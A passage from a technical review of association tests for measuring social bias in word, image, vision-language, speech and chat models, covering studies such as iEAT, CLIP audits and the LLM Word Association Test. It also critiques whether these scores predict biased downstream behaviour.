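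The stimulus is a phrase that describes a person by twelve characteristics, including age, race, religion, social class and weight, and ends in the neutral word "person". The tester replaces one characteristic, for example "white" with "black", and measures how much the valence of "person" changes. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' mean valences over many combinations of the other characteristics, divided by the standard deviation of all the valences.

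Before measuring any group, the tester can check this method by projecting ordinary words onto $v$ and comparing the results with human ratings of pleasantness. Most cosine tests lack such a check. Zhang and colleagues found correlations between 0.75 and 0.87 when they used the last token of each word. With the first token, the correlations for three of the four models fell to about 0.4, although Husse and Spitz had seen no effect from this choice in older models. The check shows that the direction tracks pleasantness in general, but the word-list problem remains because the 50 training words come from the 2017 lists.

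The approach also works for dimensions other than valence. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) learns a gender direction in a Dutch version of BERT from thousands of contextual vectors of gendered words. It then projects job titles onto that direction to see whether cues such as "she" shift their positions.

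## Testing image models and models that link images with text

Because a single pixel cannot represent a concept the way a word such as "love" can, a test on pictures compares one vector for each whole image. Steed and Caliskan (2021) introduced this version, the Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*. iEAT keeps WEAT's effect size and permutation test. The tester has to choose pictures for every concept and a model layer to take the vectors from, and either choice can reverse a result.

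### Finding pictures for a word

An image search for "pleasantness" returns mostly cartoons and pictures of the word itself. Steed and Caliskan therefore turned to an older study in which people had rated words for pleasantness and for how easily they call up an image. They took eleven words from each end, such as "sunset" and "baby" or "morgue" and "vomit", and collected about five pictures per word, or 55 per attribute set. Where an IAT already used pictures, they mostly reused them. For other words they followed a fixed procedure:

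1. If CIFAR-100, a standard set of small labelled photographs, has a category for the word, draw pictures from it at random. Only three of more than 105 words had one.
2. Otherwise, search Google Images and take the first results that show only the thing itself, on a plain background, with no text and no cartoons.
3. If none of the first 50 results qualifies, add a clarifying term, such as "biology lab" for "biology".
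4. Crop each picture to a square around the object or person.

Every picture used to represent "family" showed equal numbers of men and women. Otherwise the test of gender and career would partly have measured the gender of the people in the family photographs.

These rules can't remove everything in a picture other than its concept. A model may place a dark-skinned face near a photograph of a coffin because both images are dark, and $d$ would count that as an unpleasant association. The word list also overlaps with the flowers-insects test, since "flower" is one of the pleasant words and "roach" one of the unpleasant ones, so part of that test's score may come only from flowers looking like other flowers. Steed and Caliskan say a positive result applies only to the sampled pictures, unless those pictures represent the concept well.

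### Choosing a layer

Steed and Caliskan tested two models from 2020, both trained without labels on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million web photographs. OpenAI's iGPT learns to predict the next pixel of an image shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Google's SimCLRv2 learns to give similar vectors to differently cropped, recoloured and blurred versions of the same picture. In each model, they used the layer whose vectors work best for recognising objects, which in iGPT is around the 20th of 48.

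At iGPT's last layer, the flowers-insects score falls from 0.34 to −0.32, and the score for a test of white and Black people with tools and weapons falls from 0.86 to −1.64. The second result is one of the strongest scores in the paper, but its p-value is 1.00 because the test is one-sided, so a reader who looks only for low p-values would miss it.

Only two of the 15 tests are significant at that layer, yet iGPT uses it to generate images. Steed and Caliskan cropped ten artificial portraits below the neck and had iGPT complete each one eight times. In the completions, 52.5% of the women wore a bikini or low-cut top, while 7.5% of the men were shirtless or wore a low-cut top.

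### What iEAT found

Eight of the 15 human biases appeared in at least one of the two models. The table lists seven of these eight, plus the main race test. It omits the eighth, a second version of the weapons test with more modern objects.

| Test | Images per target | iGPT $d$ ($p$) | SimCLRv2 $d$ ($p$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects, pleasantness | 35 | 0.34 (0.07) | 1.69 (<0.001) |
| Male / female, career and family | 40 | 0.62 (<0.01) | 0.74 (<0.001) |
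| Male / female, science and liberal arts | 40 | 0.44 (0.02) | −0.10 (0.67) |
| White / Black, tools and weapons | 6 | 0.86 (0.07) | 1.38 (<0.01) |
| Other people / Arab Muslims, pleasantness | 10 | 0.86 (0.02) | 1.06 (<0.01) |
| Light / dark skin, pleasantness | 7 | 1.26 (<0.01) | −0.19 (0.71) |
| Thin / fat, pleasantness | 10 | 1.67 (<0.001) | −0.30 (0.74) |
| European / African American, pleasantness | 6 | −0.62 (0.85) | −0.57 (0.83) |

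Steed and Caliskan use a lenient criterion, under which a test passes if $p$ is below 0.1 in at least one of the two models. If neither model had any bias and their results were independent, a test would pass 19% of the time, or about three times in 15. Eight tests passed, which is well above that, and all eight also have $p$ below 0.05 in at least one model. A strict correction for 30 comparisons requires $p$ below 0.0017. Three results certainly meet it: flowers-insects and gender-career in SimCLRv2, and weight in iGPT.

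To check for false positives, Steed and Caliskan randomly partitioned the flowers-insects images 1,000 times. They got $p$ below 0.1 in 10.3% of the partitions and below 0.01 in 1.2%. A permutation test should produce these rates by construction, so the check mainly confirms that the code works.

Another set of pictures might still give a different result, as the race test suggests. Steed and Caliskan attribute the non-significant results to small samples, but the weapons test shows that six images per group are enough for a low p-value. Both race scores also point away from the human bias. With 40 new pictures per group, iGPT's score went from −0.62 to 1.16, with $p$ below 0.001. A larger sample can make a weak effect significant, but a reversal this large means that the choice of pictures mattered a great deal. Steed and Caliskan also report these later tests inconsistently. They call the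 difference between white and Black women insignificant in the text, but their table gives it a score of 1.51, the largest pleasantness score in the set.

### Image targets with text attributes

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce vectors in the same space. Training raises the cosine similarity between an image and its own caption and lowers it for mismatched pairs. A tester can therefore compare photographs of people with words, or names with pictures, and doesn't need to find pictures that represent "pleasant". Cosine similarity is also better justified as a measure here than in a language model, because CLIP classifies an image by choosing the text label with the highest cosine similarity to it.

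In *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) checked the single-item test on 900 pictures that people had rated for pleasantness. CLIP's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.77. This supports using the test on pictures in general, but it may be weaker evidence for faces, which differ from one another much less than a war scene differs from a lake.

Researchers have used the shared space to look for many stereotypes. *MultiModal Bias* (2023) matched images of religious groups against 60 positive and 60 negative words and found "terrorist" and "oppression" among the words closest to the images of Islam and Judaism. Caliskan's group has run the most detailed audits.

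### American identity

Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, tested CLIP and two related models, SLIP and BLIP. The targets were photographs from the Chicago Face Database. The database shows 597 volunteers, all recruited in the United States, in identical grey T-shirts against a white background, and records each person's self-reported race or ethnicity. The attributes were eight words such as "we" and "ours" and eight such as "they" and "theirs". A positive score means that white faces are closer to the "we" words.

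| Comparison | BLIP | CLIP | SLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| White / Asian | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| White / Black | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| White / Latina or Latino | 0.65 | 0.45 | −0.49 |

The paper's summary describes white people as closer to the in-group words than all three other groups, but only the comparison with Asian people holds in every model. The groups differ in size, so Wolfe and Caliskan used a pooled standard deviation and replaced the permutation test with a t-test. The resulting scores can exceed 2 and are not on the same scale as WEAT's $d$.

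Wolfe and Caliskan also compared the faces with single phrases. "A photo of someone who is patriotic" was closer to white faces in all nine comparisons, eight of them significant. "A photo of someone who is an immigrant to America" was much closer to Asian and Latino faces in all three models. A phrase about treating all races equally was closer to the non-white groups in BLIP and CLIP, but in SLIP the result was reversed for Asian and Black faces. Each result depends on one phrase, and Wolfe and Caliskan acknowledge that other wording could change the results.

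BLIP can also answer questions about a picture. When asked whether the person was American, it answered yes for 96.7% of white people, 68.5% of Black people, 61.1% of Latinos and 2.8% of Asians. These differences are far starker than any of the association scores, which also don't predict the order of the groups. In BLIP's association scores, the gap from white faces on the "we" words was smaller for Asian faces than for Latino faces, and the gap on the immigrant phrase was smaller for Asian faces than for either of the other two groups. The two experiments used different versions of BLIP, which may explain some of the mismatch.

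In a third experiment, an image generator guided by CLIP altered each photograph to match "an American person". The pixel brightness of the skin rose by 35% for Black faces, 15.7% for white faces and 13% for Asian faces. Since white and Asian faces also became lighter, some of the change may come from the generator rather than the word "American".

### Faces of mixed ancestry

Hypodescent, or the "one-drop rule", is the habit of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the minority group. To test CLIP for it, Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan used an image generator to blend a Black, Asian or Latino face into a white one in 21 steps. They made 1,000 such series for each of six pairings, always within one gender. At each step they checked whether the image was closer to the minority label, such as "a photo of a Black person", or to the white one. These are the shares that went to the minority label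 at the midpoint:

| Blend | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Asian-white | 89.1% | 47.2% |
| Latino-white | 75.8% | 45.2% |
| Black-white | 69.7% | 53.8% |

The effect is strong for women. For men, it is slight in one pairing and absent in the other two. The human studies, however, found a stronger effect for men.

The white label's similarity barely changed across a series, so the minority label's similarity largely decided the outcome. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that CLIP treats white as the default. *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2022), a related audit, supports them. When the options included a plain "person" label, CLIP chose it for 47.9% of white people and for at most 5% of each other group listed. But a model that seldom uses the label "white" will also seem to follow a one-drop rule, even if it doesn't treat mixed ancestry differently. CLIP's developers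 had already found that it gave the white label to only 58.3% of the people whom human raters had classed as white.

The result also depends on giving CLIP only two labels. When the researchers added "mixed race" as a label for the blends of Black and white men, CLIP on average matched the intermediate faces more closely to it than to the other two. They tested one version of CLIP, so other versions may behave differently.

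### Sexual objectification

In *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested nine CLIP models for a human tendency to disregard the emotions of people seen as sexual objects. They used standardised photographs of women, either fully or partly clothed. The models associated the fully clothed women more strongly with emotion, with effect sizes above 0.8 for anger and 0.5 for sadness. A captioning program built on CLIP mentioned emotions less than half as often for the partly clothed women. Since both sets show women, this comparison measures the effect of clothing, not a difference between the sexes. Another experiment compared women with men and found sexual descriptions more closely associated with female scientists, doctors and executives than with male ones.

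### What predicts the scores of 131 models

Most audits cover only a few models, which leaves open why the scores differ. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, ran 26 tests on each of 131 CLIP models, producing 3,406 scores. The models were trained on 26 datasets and had 55 architectures. Every test measured associations with pleasantness, and the tests covered all four combinations of image or text targets with image or text attributes.

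For the attributes, Ghate and colleagues chose the 25 most pleasant and 25 most unpleasant items from collections of pictures and words that people had rated. This reduced the variance of the scores by 4.8% overall and by 34% in the text-only tests. Some of the items are not neutral about social groups. The unpleasant pictures include two of Ku Klux Klan rallies, and the pleasant words include "brotherhood".

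| First / second target | Mean $d$ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| Instruments / weapons | 1.49 | 0.39 |
| European / African American | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Women / men | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| Young / old | 0.01 | 0.74 |

The age average combines opposite results, with young people scoring as more pleasant in text-only tests and old people in image-only ones. The race score also reverses, on average, when the targets are photographs and the attributes are words. Overall, 78.9% of the scores are in the expected direction, but eight of the 26 tests are about flowers or instruments. Even if all the scores on those eight tests were in the expected direction, the share for social groups would be about 69%, compared with 50% by chance.

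Ghate and colleagues then used a regression to separate the influence of training data, architecture, model size and dataset size. Training data was the strongest predictor. Their baseline was CC12M, a dataset whose makers had replaced people's names with a generic "person" token. Training on the other main dataset families raised $d$ by 0.23 to 0.61 over this baseline.

DFN, a set of image-text pairs that a neural network selected for quality from a larger pool called CommonPool, has the highest figure, 0.61. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) had proposed that filtering could increase bias because a filter that relies on CLIP may favour content that fits CLIP's stereotypes. Yet DataComp, also filtered from CommonPool, scored 0.36, slightly below the 0.40 for CommonPool itself. That comparison is imperfect because the CommonPool family includes filtered versions, but it doesn't support a general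 rule that filtering increases bias. The confidence intervals for DFN and the other families also overlap, and the paper reports no direct test of the difference.

Architecture and model size had no significant effect, but it is too early to rule out dataset size. Ghate and colleagues also report no significant effect of dataset size, though its p-value was 0.037 and their threshold was 0.01. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues studied 43 CLIP models and found that dataset size did affect a different bias, the snap judgements people make about character from faces.

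### When a high score is a good sign

Ghate and colleagues also compared the scores with accuracy on 35 image classification and retrieval tasks, and reported that bias often rises with performance. Most of the evidence comes from the two tests that involve no social group. The correlations were between 0.44 and 0.69 for flowers and insects and between 0.71 and 0.82 for instruments and weapons. Among the social tests, the only significant positive correlation was 0.35, for race in the image-only setting. Most of the correlations for race and age were not significant, and two of the gender correlations were negative.

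To score high on the flowers-insects test, a model must be able to tell flowers from insects and pleasant scenes from unpleasant ones. A model with poor vectors can't do either, so its score will be near zero. We would therefore expect scores on this test to rise with accuracy, and this harms nobody. The same pattern in race scores would be more worrying, but they did not rise as reliably.

The same problem affects the dataset comparison, because the regression estimates one effect per dataset across all 26 tests. Some of DFN's 0.61 may come from representing flowers and weapons more accurately. Repeating the regression on the social tests alone would show whether it does. Testers should leave the flowers-insects score out of any average they call "bias".

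### Speech

The Speech Embedding Association Test (SpEAT), which Slaughter and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares recordings of speakers. According to the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), SpEAT has revealed stronger social biases in the main speech models than in traditional acoustic measurements. A speech model produces a vector for each short stretch of sound, so the tester averages these vectors within each layer and then across layers. *Emo-bias* (2024), which describes this averaging, prints the effect size formula with sums in the numerator where WEAT has means. Code that followed the formula literally would multiply $d$ by the number of recordings per set.

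*On the social bias of speech self-supervised models* (2024) tracked the score during training and found the largest effects for gender, with biases generally more pronounced late in training. One family of models, MelHuBERT, had significantly higher scores than the others before any training. An untrained network can't have learned a stereotype, so that difference must come from the network's design and the sound of the recordings. Testing an untrained copy of a model alongside the trained one shows how much of the score was present before training.

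## What a bias score says about a model's behaviour

An association test measures intrinsic bias, which is bias in a model's internal vectors. Most people who run one want to know about downstream bias, which is unfair treatment of people when the model performs a task. Researchers disagree about whether intrinsic bias predicts downstream bias, and their results depend heavily on how closely the test matches the task.

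### Word vectors inside a larger system

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues knew of no research confirming that a lower WEAT score makes an application fairer, although many papers on reducing bias relied on that assumption. They tested it in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*:

1. Train word vectors with word2vec or with fastText, a related algorithm that also uses the letter sequences inside words.
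2. Raise or lower the bias, either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving selected words in the finished vectors.
3. Run WEAT on each version of the vectors.
4. Train a new system on top of each version and measure how much better it works for one group than for another.
5. Compute the correlation between the WEAT scores and these gaps.

One task was coreference resolution, which means working out whom a pronoun refers to. The test sentences came from WinoBias, a dataset that pairs sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" with versions that swap the pronoun's gender. A biased system does better when the pronoun fits the stereotype of the job. The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets.

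Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained hundreds of models and found no correlation between WEAT scores and bias in the systems that used the embeddings that held in all conditions. For coreference, the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec, but there was none with fastText. For English hate speech, there was no overall relationship. The correlation with recall, the share of real hate speech that a system catches, was positive when the researchers had altered the finished vectors and negative when they had altered the training text. The Spanish results showed no overall positive correlation. The researchers advise against using WEAT to judge whether a debiasing method works, but still consider it useful for studying bias in human writing.

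Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, pointed out a mismatch in this design. The WEAT lists covered careers, mathematics and science, while WinoBias is about particular jobs. They repeated the experiment with 45 sets of vectors and took the WEAT words from the test data of each task. For coreference, the correlations rose from between −0.22 and 0.11 with the original lists to between 0.83 and 0.91. For hate speech, matching the words barely helped, with correlations between −0.23 and 0.33. Katô and Miyao suggest that a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hateful, so the vectors of single words leave out much of what the detector uses.

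The coreference result is impressive, but Katô and Miyao measured WEAT on the same expanded versions of the matched lists that they had used to alter the vectors. When they moved "secretary" towards female words, they changed both the WEAT score and the information available to the coreference system. This shows that the score changes when someone deliberately alters the relevant words, but it is weaker evidence that the score would predict differences between unaltered vectors. A score of zero also did not guarantee fairness, because systems built on such vectors still had a gap of about 0.1 on WinoBias.

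Studies of language models also found that the choice of test data matters. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined another intrinsic measure, which had correlated strongly with downstream bias when both were computed on the same dataset. When the intrinsic measure was computed on a different dataset, it explained only 2.5% of the variation in downstream bias. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) reports a strong correlation between Tan and Celis's version of the test and gender bias in classifying people's occupations from their biographies. But that comparison covered only five models, so one unusual model could have produced much of the correlation.

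### Retrieval without retraining

Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, found a much stronger link. They tested two sizes of CLIP and a related model, BLIP-2, on retrieval, in which a model returns the texts closest to a picture or the pictures closest to a text. They did not retrain the models. One experiment worked as follows:

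1. Take 1,000 face pictures from one group, such as Black women.
2. Give each picture a WEFAT score against 25 positive and 25 negative words, placed in neutral sentences.
3. Retrieve the 500 closest sentences for each picture. Each sentence contains one of about 20,000 words that people have rated for pleasantness.
4. Average the ratings of the retrieved words, and compute the rank correlation between these averages and the WEFAT scores.

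The researchers ran 114 analyses with six groups defined by race and gender, and the correlations averaged 0.83. They controlled the materials by using standardised photographs, neutral sentences and human ratings. One of their baselines replaced the face pictures with ordinary pictures of animals, objects, people and scenes, and its correlations were 0.84 for retrieving text and 0.87 for retrieving pictures.

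However, the two measures overlap heavily, because both depend on the picture's cosine similarity to words. A picture that lies closer to positive words therefore tends to retrieve positive words. Ghate and colleagues reply that the relationship is not trivial because the correlation varies between groups. In one experiment with BLIP-2, it was 0.86 for white women and 0.51 for Asian men. This variation shows that the overlap is incomplete. But the baseline correlations are about as high as those in the bias experiments, so most of the 0.83 probably reflects how the model's vector space works in general.

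The correlations also compare pictures within one group. They show that the pictures of Black women with the most negative scores retrieve the most negative words, but not whether the group with the lowest average score gets the worst results. The finding is still useful for a search engine built directly on CLIP, because there the association score measures something very close to what users receive.

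### Why the studies disagree

Ghate and colleagues say retraining is an important difference from earlier work, because a system can learn new associations from its task data. They cite a 2023 study by Cabello and colleagues, who retrained image-and-text models for particular tasks and found no consistent link between intrinsic and downstream bias. Given that result, the type of model probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

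Retraining can't be the whole explanation either. Katô and Miyao trained a new coreference system on each set of vectors and still found correlations of about 0.9 when the words were matched. How closely the measures match explains more of the evidence. Correlations are high when the test and the task use the same items in nearly the same way, and low when the task depends on other information, such as the rest of a tweet. Researchers would have to apply matched measures to the same models before and after retraining to separate the two influences.

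### Asking a chat model directly

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned the IAT into a prompt so that they could test closed chat models without access to the models' vectors. The final version appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025 as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. Later researchers call the method the LLM (large language model) Word Association Test.

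The tester gives the model a shuffled list of attribute words and two group labels, for example "Julia" and "Ben", and asks it to write one label after each word. Let $X_a$ be the words that the stereotype links to label $a$, and $X_b$ the words that it links to label $b$. If $N(a,X_a)$ is the number of words in $X_a$ that received label $a$, the score is

$$\text{bias}=\frac{N(a,X_a)}{|X_a|}+\frac{N(b,X_b)}{|X_b|}-1$$

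The bias score is 1 if every choice fits the stereotype, −1 if every choice contradicts it and 0 if the choices are balanced. In one reply, GPT-4 assigned five of seven humanities subjects to "girl" and five of seven sciences to "boy", which gives 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. A single reply like this means little, because a model that chose labels by coin toss would score at least as high about 9% of the time. In another reply, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", which a model choosing by coin toss would do on average once in 65,536 replies.

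The formula printed in the 2024 version divides by the number of words each label received, but its worked example divides by the number of words in each attribute set, as above. If Julia gets three of seven wedding words and Ben gets six of seven office words, the worked example gives 0.29 and the printed formula gives 0.35. The printed formula also divides by zero when a model gives every word the same label.

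Bai and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, on 21 stereotypes with 33,600 prompts. They found bias on 19 of the 21, although the bias on sexual orientation favoured gay people. Larger models tended to have higher bias scores. GPT-4 had shown almost no bias on standard benchmarks, where it correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of deliberately ambiguous questions. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) applied the method to seven models in English and Spanish. Most paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", but showed no bias when asked directly.

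The strongest racial results came from the words "black" and "dark", which also have negative meanings unrelated to people, so the results for names are better evidence about social groups. Scores were lower for African and Arab names, and Asian and Hispanic names showed no bias.

The test keeps the IAT's design of two groups and two sets of attributes, and takes most of its stimuli from IATs. It drops the vectors, cosine similarity and $d$, so anisotropy cannot distort it, but it doesn't measure how strong each association is. A model that associates every office word only slightly more strongly with "Ben" than with "Julia" may still choose "Ben" every time. Bai and colleagues don't necessarily want a score of zero, since a model that cannot recognise stereotypes might also get one.

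To compare the test with its predecessors, the researchers ran the same prompts through one of OpenAI's embedding models. The scores correlated with GPT-4's at 0.36 for individual prompts and 0.72 when averaged by category. The two methods seem to measure related things, but an embedding score is a poor substitute for testing the chat model itself.

### From associations to decisions

Bai and colleagues also gave the models decisions to make. For example, a model wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, then chose who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. Decisions were biased on 19 of the 21 topics, though less strongly than the word associations. In GPT-4, the odds of a discriminatory decision were multiplied by 2.68 for each one-point rise in the association score. If the odds were even at a score of 0, the probability of a discriminatory decision would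 be about 73% at a score of 1.

That link is probably overstated. GPT-4 did the word task and the decision task in the same prompt, so its earlier answers were in its context when it made the decision. A model that had just written "Ben" after "management" might choose Ben for the workshop only because that matched its earlier answer. The decision task also forced the model to give each person a different role. GPT-4 showed less bias when the researchers asked a yes-or-no question about one person at a time.

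*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) measured associations and decisions separately in eight newer chat models, using Chilean surnames, some of them typical of the country's elite. To measure associations, it had each model divide 100 points among possible outcomes for each surname, such as attending a more or less prestigious university. To measure decisions, it had the model evaluate 192 invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Only the name changed between versions of an application.

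Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones, but the surnames made practically no difference to its decisions. In five of the eight models, the effect on decisions was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Llama 4 Maverick was the only model whose decisions showed a statistically detectable advantage for elite surnames, and it had one of the weakest associations.

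Across the eight models, the correlation between associations and decisions was 0.20. This estimate is very imprecise, and nearly all the decision effects were close to zero, which left little variation for the associations to predict. The result for Gemini is more informative because it shows that a model can have a strong association without it affecting a decision.

The two studies may disagree because Abdullah X gave the models evidence about each applicant's merits, while Bai and colleagues set tasks with no clearly right answer. A stereotype can influence a decision more when there is little relevant evidence. The studies also used different models, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

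### Reasoning before answering

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) ran the word association test with and without this step. They tested 15 of the original stereotypes, running each one 50 times per condition. The table shows the average scores.

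| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning | How they added reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 | switched from GPT-4.1 to o3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 | turned on a setting |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 | turned on a setting |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 | changed the prompt |

Reasoning lowered the scores by about 69% for GPT and Claude, but had no significant effect on Gemini or Llama. The Claude result is better evidence because the GPT result compares two separate models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which may differ in other ways.

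Apsel and Jones then tested words that are neutral in themselves but tend to appear near positive or negative words. "Restore" often occurs near words such as "peace", and "cause" near words such as "damage". Reasoning did not significantly change these associations in any model. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values from the models' training, which discourages social stereotypes but does not cover associations with words like "restore".

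A low score could mean that the model recognised a stereotype and avoided it on this task. Apsel and Jones did not test whether the model's decisions also became fairer, and they warn that bias could persist in other forms. Testers should report whether reasoning was on and account for that setting when they compare models.

### Hiring audits

Some audits combine association tests with direct tests of behaviour. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi wrote 20 job advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive", which earlier research had linked to men, and 20 with words such as "supportive". They prompted six small chat models to act as a recruiter and rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. The candidates differed only in gender, and the prompt gave no information about their experience.

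| Candidate | "Competitive" advertisements | "Supportive" advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 6.72 | 7.53 |
| Men | 6.85 | 7.11 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty for women in competitive advertisements, because the difference between the two kinds of advertisement was significant for women but not for men. But women scored 0.13 points lower than men in the competitive advertisements and 0.42 points higher in the supportive ones, so the models mainly steered women towards supportive jobs. A significant result for women and a non-significant one for men also doesn't prove that the two effects differ, which would require a direct test.

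The researchers then ran WEAT with the advertisements as targets and male and female words as attributes. The competitive advertisements were closer to the male words, with effect sizes from 1.01 to 1.45. These scores came from two embedding models, not from the six chat models that rated the candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi acknowledge that the scores are only indirect evidence about the chat models.

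Their other experiments weaken the connection further. Job titles alone had WEAT scores of 1.42 and 1.45, but their wording had no significant effect on the ratings when the chat models saw only the titles. Full descriptions did affect the ratings of women, although one embedding model gave them a lower WEAT score of 1.01. When the chat models played job seekers instead of recruiters, the effect on women nearly disappeared, even though the advertisements and their WEAT scores were the same. The scores confirm that the advertisements' wording is gendered, but they did not predict when it would change a model's behaviour.

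Audits of outcomes avoid this gap. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested systems that use embeddings to match résumés with real job advertisements. Kitahara and Yamaguchi report that these systems favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons and that Black men fared worst. The percentage measures how often the systems favoured those names, not by how much. Kitahara and Yamaguchi also cite an audit by An and colleagues (2025) with over 360,000 randomised résumés, in which leading chat models gave Black men lower scores but favoured Black women. A test that compared only Black and white names could miss that pattern, because the two effects would partly cancel.

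### Developers' use of the tests

Developers of embedding models can run the original tests on their own vectors. Google ran WEAT on its Universal Sentence Encoder in 2018, before May and colleagues tested that encoder with SEAT. This makes sense because customers use the vectors directly, but any system they build with them still needs its own test.

Ready-made software has made the test easier to run. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) presents a Python package with a WEAT function. The user supplies four word lists, the number of reshuffles for the permutation test and a line of code that selects the vector. The paper's example for BERT uses five words per list, fewer than the recommended minimum of eight. To predict behaviour in a particular application, a developer should replace the example's lists with words from that application and run the test on the model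 that the application will use.
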